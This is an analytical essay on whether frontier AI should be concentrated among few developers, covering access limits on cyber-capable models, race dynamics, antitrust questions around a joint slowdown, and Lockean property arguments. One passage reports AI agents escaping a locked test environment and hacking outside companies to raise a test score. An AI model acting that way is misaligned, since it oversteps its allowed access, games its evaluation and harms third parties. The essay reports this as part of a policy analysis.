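In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic partly agrees. It says public models already find many flaws, but claims that Mythos Preview is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks, which supports Anthropic's claim about exploitation. Exploitation matters more to attackers than finding flaws does, because they gain nothing from a flaw they can't use.

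Releasing a model adds danger only to the extent that it lets attackers do more than they can with the tools they already have. After the June order, Anthropic tested weaker models on the flaws that had prompted it, and several of them, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, also found the flaws. Restricting Fable 5 therefore protected nobody for tasks like these. Restriction can reduce the danger only for tasks that freely available models cannot do.

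It also becomes less effective as more organisations get access. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its account. The chance that at least one of n organisations does so is

1 − 0.999^n

or 18% for 200 organisations and 86% for 2,000. Anthropic itself expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools. A programme large enough to include them all would almost certainly let some attackers in. A leaked account does less damage than leaked weights, however, because Anthropic keeps customers' traffic for 30 days to look for misuse and can cut a customer off.

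### Whether defenders can use the head start

The head start ends when attackers can get an equally good model without safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*). OpenAI seems to have had one by November. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists hacking test scores of 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber and 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, although the two companies' models did different tasks. OpenAI also restricts access to its model, so the head start did not end when that model arrived.

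Restricting access to a model can limit misuse only until an equally capable open-weight model is released. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking. On that estimate, an open-weight match for Mythos Preview was due in October or November 2026, or somewhat later given the closed models' large gains that April.

Six months is plenty of time to fix one flaw, but Mythos Preview found thousands. By 22 May it had flagged 6,202 flaws in open-source software as serious. Security researchers, nearly all from independent firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 62% were serious. If the same share of the rest are serious, the total is nearly 3,900. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them.

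If maintainers fixed those 75 in the 45 days after the April announcement, they were fixing 50 a month. To fix 3,900 in the six and a half months before an equally capable open-weight model was expected, they would have had to fix 600 a month, twelve times as many. The pace has probably risen since May, because many of the reports were recent and Anthropic may have missed some fixes. But a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

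Companies fix their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a model anyone could use. A head start is therefore most useful to organisations with paid engineers. Open-source projects are shortest of people's time. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) offers $35 million for open-source security, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion for defenders. Both offers are credits for the companies' own models, so they help only as far as AI can do the checking and patching itself.

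The head-start argument applies less well to biology. Anthropic reports that its Mythos-class models outperformed specialised ones at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Biologists have no list of flaws to patch, and preparing vaccines or better detection could take years. D may therefore be so large that a few months' head start makes little difference. A restriction on biology would have to last much longer to be useful, and its supporters would have to defend it as a long-term measure.

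### Who gets access

In April, Anthropic chose its partners by invitation. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations then spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Some of the first partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access could give them an advantage over competitors that Anthropic had not invited.

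Anthropic gave a clearer criterion when it expanded the programme in June. It said that a successful attack on any new partner's software could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Harm on that scale is a good reason to give an organisation access first. This criterion also partly answers the objection that everyone else loses protection, because a fix in widely used software protects all its users, even those without access to the model. But such fixes do not help a hospital with flaws in software that only it uses.

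Since October, security teams have been able to apply under published rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access.

| Level | Main uses | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, studying malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
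| Specialized | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

These rules are fairer than access by invitation. A small testing firm without the usual accreditation can offer other evidence, such as certified staff and a recent test report, and rejected applicants can try again after seven days. But an independent researcher cannot get beyond the first level, however skilled. Anthropic reviews applications for the top level together with the US government, so a foreign company that tests power grids depends partly on the US government for that access. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

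The June order selected people much more crudely, by nationality, which reveals little about whether someone intends to attack a computer system. Any American could have used Fable 5, but a British hospital's security team could not. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the American use of export controls. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted legislation to set out a fair process based on technical facts.

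### Lighter measures

Between April and June, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public entirely, even for harmless uses such as translation. It argued that no developer had safeguards strong enough to block only the dangerous uses, and repeated this on 2 June. On 9 June it released Fable 5 with safeguards that it considered strong enough. It may have finished them that week, or its earlier statement may have been cautious, and outsiders could not tell which. Either way, once the safeguards worked, Anthropic could no longer justify withholding the whole model.

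In August, Anthropic began letting business customers use Mythos 5 without direct access. They can have the model scan their own code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they cannot give it other instructions. The service protects many organisations that Anthropic has not vetted for direct access. It is less useful to a researcher who needs to attempt an attack to find out whether a flaw is serious.

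Safeguards also limit honest users, and they do so unevenly, though they affect under 5% of sessions on average. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to the older model, so a biologist lost much of the new model's benefit while a lawyer lost almost none. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers.

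### Commercial motives and outside checks

Restricting access can also be good for business. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's announcement to OpenAI's in 2019, when OpenAI publicised the dangers of GPT-2 while withholding it from nearly everyone. OpenAI released the full model later that year. Axios observes that selective access lets the companies keep dangerous abilities from attackers while selling them to approved customers.

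Some of Anthropic's limits had openly commercial reasons. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions after two weeks and restore it when the company had enough computing power. The block on distillation also protects Anthropic's income, although its stated reason was that a rival could release the copied abilities without safeguards.

A company that profits from a restriction may still be right about the danger. Vetting customers also loses Anthropic some sales, because some organisations would pay for Mythos but fail the checks or never apply. Commercial motives matter most when the public cannot check the company's claims. Schneier complained mainly that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic released no details, in effect asking people to trust it.

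Anthropic replies that publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. For many of these flaws, it instead published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the text has not changed and that Anthropic had it when it said it did. Until then, nobody can check how serious the flaw is.

Restriction also leaves fewer outsiders able to find faults in the model itself. Developers respond by giving access to selected testers. Anthropic worked with the British institute, private testing firms and the US government before releasing Fable 5, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government testers in both countries. These testers can check the most important claims, but they cannot try as many ideas as thousands of independent researchers could.

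Another objection is that a private company should not make these decisions alone. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for Project Glasswing's work. Until such a body exists, the developer has to decide, because it is the first to know what its model can do. The government can overrule that decision, as it did three days after Fable 5's release, but government control is not automatically more open. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's letter did not explain the specific security concern.

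### What the danger justifies

The danger comes from particular uses, which do not always require the strongest model. In Anthropic's November results, Opus 5.5, a cheaper general-purpose model, scored 67.6% on the hacking test without its safeguards, higher than the 61.7% scored by Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had reserved for vetted users. Anthropic's October rules accordingly cover hacking with its Opus and Sonnet models as well as with Mythos.

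Restricting one use can require control over the whole model. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, and anyone who had those weights could run the model without Anthropic's classifiers. Unless developers learn to remove dangerous abilities from the weights, restricting those abilities means keeping the weights private, even though most of what the model does is harmless. The danger of hacking does not justify control over prices, or over customers who want to build a rival model.

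The justification is also temporary. Once attackers can download an equally capable model, withholding the closed one handicaps only defenders. A developer can make the argument again for a stronger model, but it would have to show that the new model adds a real danger and that defenders can use the time before attackers catch up.

The misuse argument for restricting access doesn't depend on whether concentration raises total output. If fifty developers each had a model as good at hacking as Mythos, each would have the same reason to vet the people who use it for hacking. A single developer would have no such reason if its model gave attackers nothing new, however much the developer's size had added to output.

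## Would fewer developers race less and take more care?

Competition can make AI more dangerous even if nobody misuses it. Checking that a model behaves safely takes time, and a developer that takes that time may lose customers to one that doesn't. With fewer rivals, it could spend longer checking with less risk of losing customers. Unlike the misuse argument, this argument depends directly on how many developers there are.

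The danger here is an accident. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed in July that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a hacking test. OpenAI paused its training, and Altman later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

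### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much care competing teams would take if only the first to finish mattered. Their model has n teams and these quantities:

- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
- s is the care a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (every precaution).
- e is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

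The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, so when μ is high, capability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, which makes losing to the rival as bad as a disaster. Neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both take every precaution, each wins half the time and no disaster occurs, so each has an expected value of 0.5. But if one team lowers its care to 0.82, it wins two-thirds of the time and its expected value rises to 0.54, while the other's falls to 0.34. The other team then has a reason to lower its care too.

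To see where this stops, suppose all n teams take care s and one of them lowers its care by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ / (e·n)

or at full care if this is above 1. With two teams, s is 0.5. Half of all races end in disaster, and each team's expected value is only 0.25. Both would be better off if both were careful, but neither gains by being careful alone, which is why Axios calls the developers' position a prisoner's dilemma.

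Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 10 | Five teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

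More teams usually mean more danger, except in the middle row when capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes a weak one less likely to win.

Frontier AI is closest to the bottom row, because outsiders test and rank each new model within days. In that row, when μ = e = 1, the chance of disaster with n teams is n/(n + 1). Merging five teams into three lowers it only from 83% to 75%, and merging the five into two lowers it to 67%. Most of the benefit comes from removing the last rival, which a merger of American companies could not do while Chinese developers remained.

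A single team in this model takes every precaution, but only because precautions in the model have no drawback except lost speed. A real monopolist could still skimp on testing to save money, or overlook a fault that a competitor would have exposed. The model also leaves out customers who would pay more for a safer product and, like Loury's, allows only one winner. The percentages illustrate the incentives and are not estimates of the real risk.

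Halving the enmity between teams does as much good as halving the number of teams, because enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) appear in the formula for s only as a product. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging.

### One Western project

Hadshar and Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, consider what would happen if Western countries combined their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in one project in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated 2025). They expect less racing between Western developers, but perhaps not much less, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could have restrained separate companies anyway. Competition also improves safety in some ways. Companies look for faults in their rivals' systems and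 publish safety research to appear more responsible, and they make safer products when customers want them and can tell the difference.

It is unclear how merging American developers would affect racing with China. A bigger lead would let the United States go more slowly later, and merging the five largest American computing fleets would add about nine months to that lead. This would more than double the current lead of three to seven months over the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese. But China might merge its own projects in response. The time gained depends on how divided a country's computing power is and how fast that power grows, not on how much the country has, so China could gain as much time as the United States even with far fewer chips.

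Hadshar and Davidson give other reasons why the American lead might not grow. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less. China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from. Even with a large lead, slowing down at the crucial moment would be politically difficult if the government had justified the project as a way to beat China.

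Hadshar and Davidson are also unsure whether a merger would make it harder to steal a model's weights. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money for security, and it would probably get the government's best protection. But it would be a more tempting target, and the attacks might start sooner. A very large project would also have more employees and buildings for spies to exploit. They think centralisation is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to. Without a merger, the government could still protect several companies or require them to protect themselves.

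They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No other Western company would have both the expertise and the motive to expose the merged project's wrongdoing. The rest of the world would probably have less access to advanced AI, since the project would not have to sell its best models to keep up with competitors. The project would also be closer to the government, because a president can work more closely with one project than with five. Its designers could let many companies adapt and sell its models and limit its legal powers. But these limits would depend on policy, so a later government could remove them more easily than it could remove competing companies' need to sell to outsiders to survive.

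Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project is probably bad overall, because the concentration of power outweighs the uncertain benefits. They hold this view tentatively and call their work a rough research note. They could be wrong if the government can properly secure only one project, if regulation fails to restrain separate companies, or if China does not speed up in response. They add that whether either arrangement is done well or badly seems to matter more than the number of projects.

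Their verdict also depends on how dangerous they think AI itself is. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%. If a merger cut that chance by a quarter, someone who started at 8% would gain two percentage points of safety. Someone who agreed with the rest of the analysis but started at 60% would gain fifteen points, and could accept a much greater concentration of power in return.

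### Staying at the front to influence the rest

Some developers argue that, however many competitors there are, at least one of the leaders should be careful, because a careful developer that dropped out would leave the lead to less careful ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he describes a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt a careful developer's published safety methods, and they may copy its practices to compete for staff. When someone joins Anthropic because of a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few of these conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

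Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback, because the leading company has the most influence but also speeds up the whole field. The race model includes this drawback but not the influence. In the bottom row, with μ = e = 1, a fifth team raises the chance of disaster from 80% to 83%, however good its intentions. To offset this, it would have to make all the teams about a sixth less hostile to one another.

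In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signatories object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticise Anthropic for dropping its commitments to pause on its own in February. Karpf (2026) similarly argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, his company is winning the race he wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

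There is better evidence for the drawback than for the benefit. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The evidence for Anthropic's influence on rivals is mostly Amodei's account, though one case supports him. In September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and a White House accord has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But Anthropic may not have needed the best model to set that example.

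The argument also needs a stopping point, or a developer could use it to justify any risk as long as its rivals were worse. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is a much weaker promise than one to pause whenever a model fails a safety test. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports having a careful developer among the leaders, but not having few leaders.

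### The proposal to slow down together

If no developer wants to slow down alone, they could agree to slow down together. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested starting with American rules. They expected the rules to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse methods to steal.

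On 12 September Amodei proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Each company would accept inspectors, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with China. He wanted training to continue, but slowly enough for developers to make their models safe and for outsiders to check them. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

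The second step could be illegal, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei wrote that the government could help by mediating the talks, and that certain safety discussions would need a narrow waiver from the law. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

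On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argued that an agreement to improve competing products more slowly violates the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, and gives subscribers less for their money. Their case relies on the companies' public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. They object only to a private agreement among competitors.

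A joint slowdown could save developers money even if it did nothing for safety. If five developers each planned to spend $10 billion on research mainly to keep up with one another, they could agree to keep the money instead, without losing customers. Developers who care about safety and developers who care only about profit could therefore sign the same agreement.

### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

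Critics also worry that a freeze would lock in the current ranking. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal antitrust agency, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that he was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic. By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 says AI companies had asked for a broad exemption, which is more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the request as a ruse.

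The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic's safety proposals to a drug company designing an approval process so expensive that generic drug makers cannot enter the market. In a post reproduced by The Code, a writer speaking for Anthropic replied that the company's preferred rules would slow only the very best models, not those catching up. The writer added that SB 53, a California AI safety law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold.

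Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on who has to slow down. If every developer had to stop where it was, a company six months behind would stay six months behind. If only the leaders had to slow down, that company could catch up, and customers would soon have more equally good models to choose from. The leaders would then lose much of their advantage, though they would also save the cost of developing the next model. A rule that applies only above a fixed level of capability would help other companies catch up in this way, but an expensive test that every developer had to pass would hurt small companies most.

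Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what pacing means or how to enforce it. Amodei's November essay partly answered this by outlining a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on self-improving AI. Such a law would solve much of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a private deal.

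### Guidance or an exemption

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge others by their overall effect on competition, a test called the "rule of reason". In March 2026, an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggested that the antitrust agencies announce they would apply this test to honest safety research. A later Lawfare article describes a coordinated pause as the hardest case and quotes one leading developer as saying it expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner".

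For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI for safety needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. A company can already ask the Department of Justice or the FTC how it would view a particular plan, and several experts wanted the agencies to answer such requests. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because the agencies could change it more easily than Congress could change a law. The Chamber chose the experts, so their informed opinions may not represent the profession as a whole.

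One expert doubted that a court could weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. A professional society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids led to dangerous construction, and the Court rejected that defence. A private agreement to slow AI development looks similar, since it also limits competition on the grounds that competition is unsafe. Guidance could not overrule the Court, so it may be enough for joint testing but not for a joint pause.

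Much cooperation is probably possible already. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists forms of cooperation from sharing accident reports to pausing together. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, and both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members share safety information. However, Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies from cooperating.

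### What needs fewer developers

An agreement can cover one subject, such as testing, and leave companies competing on price and quality. It can also end on a fixed date. A merger ends all competition between the companies, and a government would struggle to separate them again. But a merger removes the risk that one company will secretly break an agreement with the other.

In the race model, a rule requiring care could reduce risk more than merging teams, if everyone obeyed it. When μ = e = 1 and nobody knows anyone's capability, five teams have an 80% chance of disaster. Merging them into two lowers it to 50%. Requiring all five to maintain a care level of 0.9 lowers it to 10%, and each team still wins as often as before. However, inspectors would have to measure care, which is much harder than counting companies.

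| Safety gain | Would common rules be enough? | What would fewer developers add? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from one another's accidents | Yes | Little |
| Testing by rivals | Yes | Nothing, because there are fewer rivals to do it |
| Minimum precautions | Yes, if inspectors can check them | Fewer companies to inspect |
| Slower progress at the frontier | Yes, if they bind everyone near it | Fewer parties to persuade |
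| Protection against theft of weights | Partly | Fewer systems to defend, but a more tempting target |
| A longer lead to spend on safety | No | Possibly several months, if China doesn't respond |

Only the last gain requires fewer developers, though having fewer would make the rules behind several of the others easier to enforce. If each developer independently had a 5% chance a year of breaking a rule undetected, the chance that at least one did so would be 10% with two developers, 23% with five and 64% with twenty. If inspectors cut each developer's chance to 1%, the figure for five developers would fall to about 5%, below the 10% for two developers with weaker inspection.

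## If concentration raises output, does that give anyone a right to control?

Suppose three developers with all the chips would produce more than thirty developers sharing them. A defender of control still has to explain why those three should decide who may use what they produce. Philosophers have long debated whether higher output justifies control in the case of land, since a farmer who fences off a common field may also grow more food on it.

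### Locke's ninety acres

John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689) contains the classic argument. People own their own labour, so someone who mixes labour with a thing that nobody owns comes to own the thing. Locke adds that this can benefit everyone else, because he estimates that an enclosed and cultivated acre yields at least ten times as much as a wild one. A farmer who lives off ten enclosed acres instead of a hundred wild ones has in effect given ninety acres to mankind. An AI developer could similarly point to everything people can do with its model that they couldn't do with the raw text and chips.

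Defenders of property often leave out the conditions Locke attached to it. Labour gives a title only if the taker leaves "enough, and as good" for others, as when someone drinks from a large river. The argument also applies only to a world that nobody has divided up yet. Where the law kept some land in an English parish common, people already had rights in it, so Locke thought nobody could enclose any of it without the other commoners' consent, even if enclosing it would raise output.

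It is also unclear how much a person's labour entitles them to. Robert Nozick asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars comes to own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. Training a model might likewise give a developer a right to the model file, or to everything people later build with the model. Customers can also appeal to their labour. Frazier (2026), in *Locke, Meet Claude*, suggests that AI tools will become more like their users' property as users tailor them to their own work. Frazier directs this argument against government interference, but a customer could use it against a developer that withdraws the tool.

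### Nozick's proviso

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) kept a weaker version of Locke's condition, known as the Lockean proviso. A person may take an unowned thing if those who can no longer use it are no worse off than if it had stayed in common use. Otherwise, the taker must compensate them.

This baseline is low, as Nozick acknowledges. He expects only catastrophes to violate the proviso, because an economy with private property produces so much more than one without it. The owner of the only water hole left in a desert may not charge whatever he likes. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from ordinary chemicals may set any terms, even if patients need the drug to live, because everyone else can still get the chemicals.

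A frontier model is more like the drug than the water hole, because training on public text leaves the text available to everyone. Chips are more like water, since two developers can't use the same chip at once, and Frazier thinks hoarded computing power could become a Lockean concern. But Nozick doesn't count losing the chance to acquire something as a harm, so a developer that bought up most of the chips would violate his proviso only if it left people worse off than the baseline.

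Nozick's remarks on patents are less favourable to long-lasting control. He would let independent inventors use what they invent, and would end a patent around the time someone else would have made the discovery anyway. Open-weight developers match closed models in about three to seven months. Independent discovery would take longer, because these developers already know the result is possible, but it would probably take far less than the 20 years of an American patent. However, a developer that merely keeps its weights secret doesn't need a patent, and it leaves others free to invent the same thing independently.

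### Cohen's objection

In *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality* (1986), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that Nozick compares private control with too few alternatives. In his example, A and B both live off the same common land. Cohen uses letters for the amounts, but suppose each gets 10 bushels of wheat. A then takes the land, hires B and organises the work better, so total output rises from 20 to 30 bushels. A keeps 18 and pays B 12. B is 2 bushels better off, so A has satisfied Nozick's proviso.

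| Arrangement | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common use | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A controls the land | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| B controls it and organises equally well | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| B controls it and organises better | 19 | 16 | 35 |
| Joint control with an equal split | 15 | 15 | 30 |

Nozick compares the second row only with the first. If B could have organised the work equally well, A's only advantage is having taken the land first. Cohen suggests that B may have held back out of consideration for A, and asks whether A should profit from being more ruthless. If B is the better organiser, A's control leaves both of them with less than they could have had but still satisfies the proviso. A might even contribute nothing, if B designs the new way of working and A only owns the land.

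Suppose instead that only A can organise the work. Then the extra 10 bushels do depend on A, but that still doesn't determine who should control the land. If A and B owned it jointly from the start, B could refuse to let A take over until A offered better terms, such as 15 bushels each. Nozick has to assume that nobody owned the land, and Cohen complains that Nozick never argues for this.

The objection applies especially to pooled computing power. If merging five fleets of chips produces a better model, much of the gain comes from combining the chips, and another competent organisation could achieve it too. Mertens and colleagues attributed 80–90% of frontier models' performance to compute. A developer has a better claim to gains from methods only it has.

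Cohen accepts that if every alternative counts, as he argues, no economic system can pass the test, because someone would always have been better off under a different arrangement. He suggests that John Rawls's difference principle might work better. It compares the worst-off position in each system, whoever occupies it, and would rank joint control, which gives each person 15, above A's control, which leaves B with 12.

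Other philosophers have revised the proviso in opposite directions. *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* uses a different baseline and concludes that nobody has ever validly appropriated a natural resource. The website Natural Rights Libertarian calls every such baseline arbitrary and argues that the proviso protects only people's right to preserve themselves. On that view, a developer could refuse almost any customer whose survival didn't depend on its model.

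### Total welfare and the Kaldor–Hicks test

A utilitarian can ignore who took what first and give control to whoever would produce the most welfare. This is the most direct argument from output to control, but it gives the developer only a weak right, because control should move if a rival or a public body would do better next year. The property-rights theory of Hart and Moore, which favours the owner whose effort matters most, has the same limitation. More output also doesn't always mean more welfare. If extra bushels matter less to someone who already has many, 15 each is better than 18 and 12, although the total is the same.

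Economists often use a test named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. If Δᵢ is the amount of money that person i gains or loses, the condition is

ΣΔᵢ > 0

Nobody has to pay any compensation. If everyone must end up at least as well off as before, there have to be actual payments tᵢ, adding up to zero, such that

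Δᵢ + tᵢ ≥ 0 for every person i

The earlier example of an AI service shows the difference. Two developers sell the same model, and a merger would let them build one worth 16 more per unit to every buyer. They would spend the same total on training whether or not they merged.

| | Two developers | One merged developer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' surplus | 1,422 | 1,152 | −270 |
| Profit before training costs | 1,422 | 2,304 | +882 |
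| Total | 2,844 | 3,456 | +612 |

The merged developer could pay its customers 270 and still be 612 better off, so the merger passes the Kaldor–Hicks test. The merger passes even if the developer pays nothing and the customers end up worse off. They would still be better off than with no AI service, so comparing the merger with a world without the service would hide their loss.

Defenders of the test reply that arranging compensation for every change would be slow and expensive, and that most people will gain more than they lose over many changes. This argument is reasonable for a government choosing where to build roads, because different people gain each time, but it is less convincing if the same few companies always gain.

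### What developers deserve

Developers and their investors may also deserve a reward for working hard and taking large risks, but that doesn't mean they deserve control. Investors in frontier AI could lose everything, and most people think someone who takes such a risk for a useful result should be rewarded. A surgeon who invents a difficult operation may deserve fame and a fortune, but not the power to decide who else may perform it. Developers may need some control to recover their costs, but that argument is about incentives and would apply even if they had succeeded through luck and with little effort.

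Many other people also contributed. Locke listed the people behind a loaf of bread, from the ploughman and the baker to those who felled timber for the plough and mined its iron. A similar list for an AI model would include the people who wrote its training text, the Google researchers who published the transformer in 2017, and the taxpayers who funded university research on neural networks. Timcke, in *The Enclosure of the Mind*, summarises the complaint as "The inputs are collective; the infrastructure is private."

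Dividing the credit is difficult when each contribution is useless without the others. Suppose a model worth $90 million needs writers' text, researchers' published work and a developer's work, and would be worth nothing if any one of them were missing. The writers, the researchers and the developer can each claim to have added the full $90 million, so their claims add up to $270 million.

Measuring each contributor by what would be lost without them also gives an odd result. No single writer matters much to a model trained on the work of millions, although the model couldn't exist without writers as a group. By the same measure, most frontier developers don't contribute much either, because a rival would have built a similar model a few months later.

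Writers' claims don't all rest on what they deserve. According to *Dream machine* (2026), some creators argue that their work belongs to them and that training on it requires their consent. Others want developers to identify the creators whose work shaped an output and pay them where appropriate, which would let training continue. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) points out that payment would be hard because web pages often don't identify their authors reliably, and a name alone isn't enough to send someone money.

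A developer can reply that copying a text takes nothing from its author. Battelle Media's *Data Is Non Rivalrous. Why Have We Enclosed It?* (2026) compares data to ideas, which a person can give away and still have. The author may still lose income if the model writes similar things more cheaply. Nozick would not count that loss, because his proviso excludes harm from ordinary competition. But the proviso concerns things that nobody owns. If labour gives the developer a right to its model, it should also give authors a right to their texts, in which case the developer needed their permission to copy them.

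### What happened when England enclosed its commons

English enclosure is the best-documented case of people taking control of a shared resource to make it more productive. From about 1750, landowners could ask Parliament to divide a parish's open fields and commons into private farms. Owners of roughly three-quarters of the land by value had to agree, so large landowners could overrule small ones.

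In *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024) compared enclosed parishes with others around 1830. Parishes chose whether to apply, so a simple comparison could mistake the reasons for enclosing for its effects. They therefore estimated the effects using the success rate of petitions from nearby parishes, which probably had similar committees of local members of Parliament checking their paperwork. They found that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45%. It also made land values more unequal, raising their Gini coefficient by 0.22. The coefficient runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, and its average was 0.74.

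The 45% applies to parishes that enclosed only because approval was more likely. Many others had already enclosed much of their land bit by bit and had less to gain. Heldring and colleagues estimate that the average effect across all parishes was 75–78% smaller, or roughly a 10% increase in yields.

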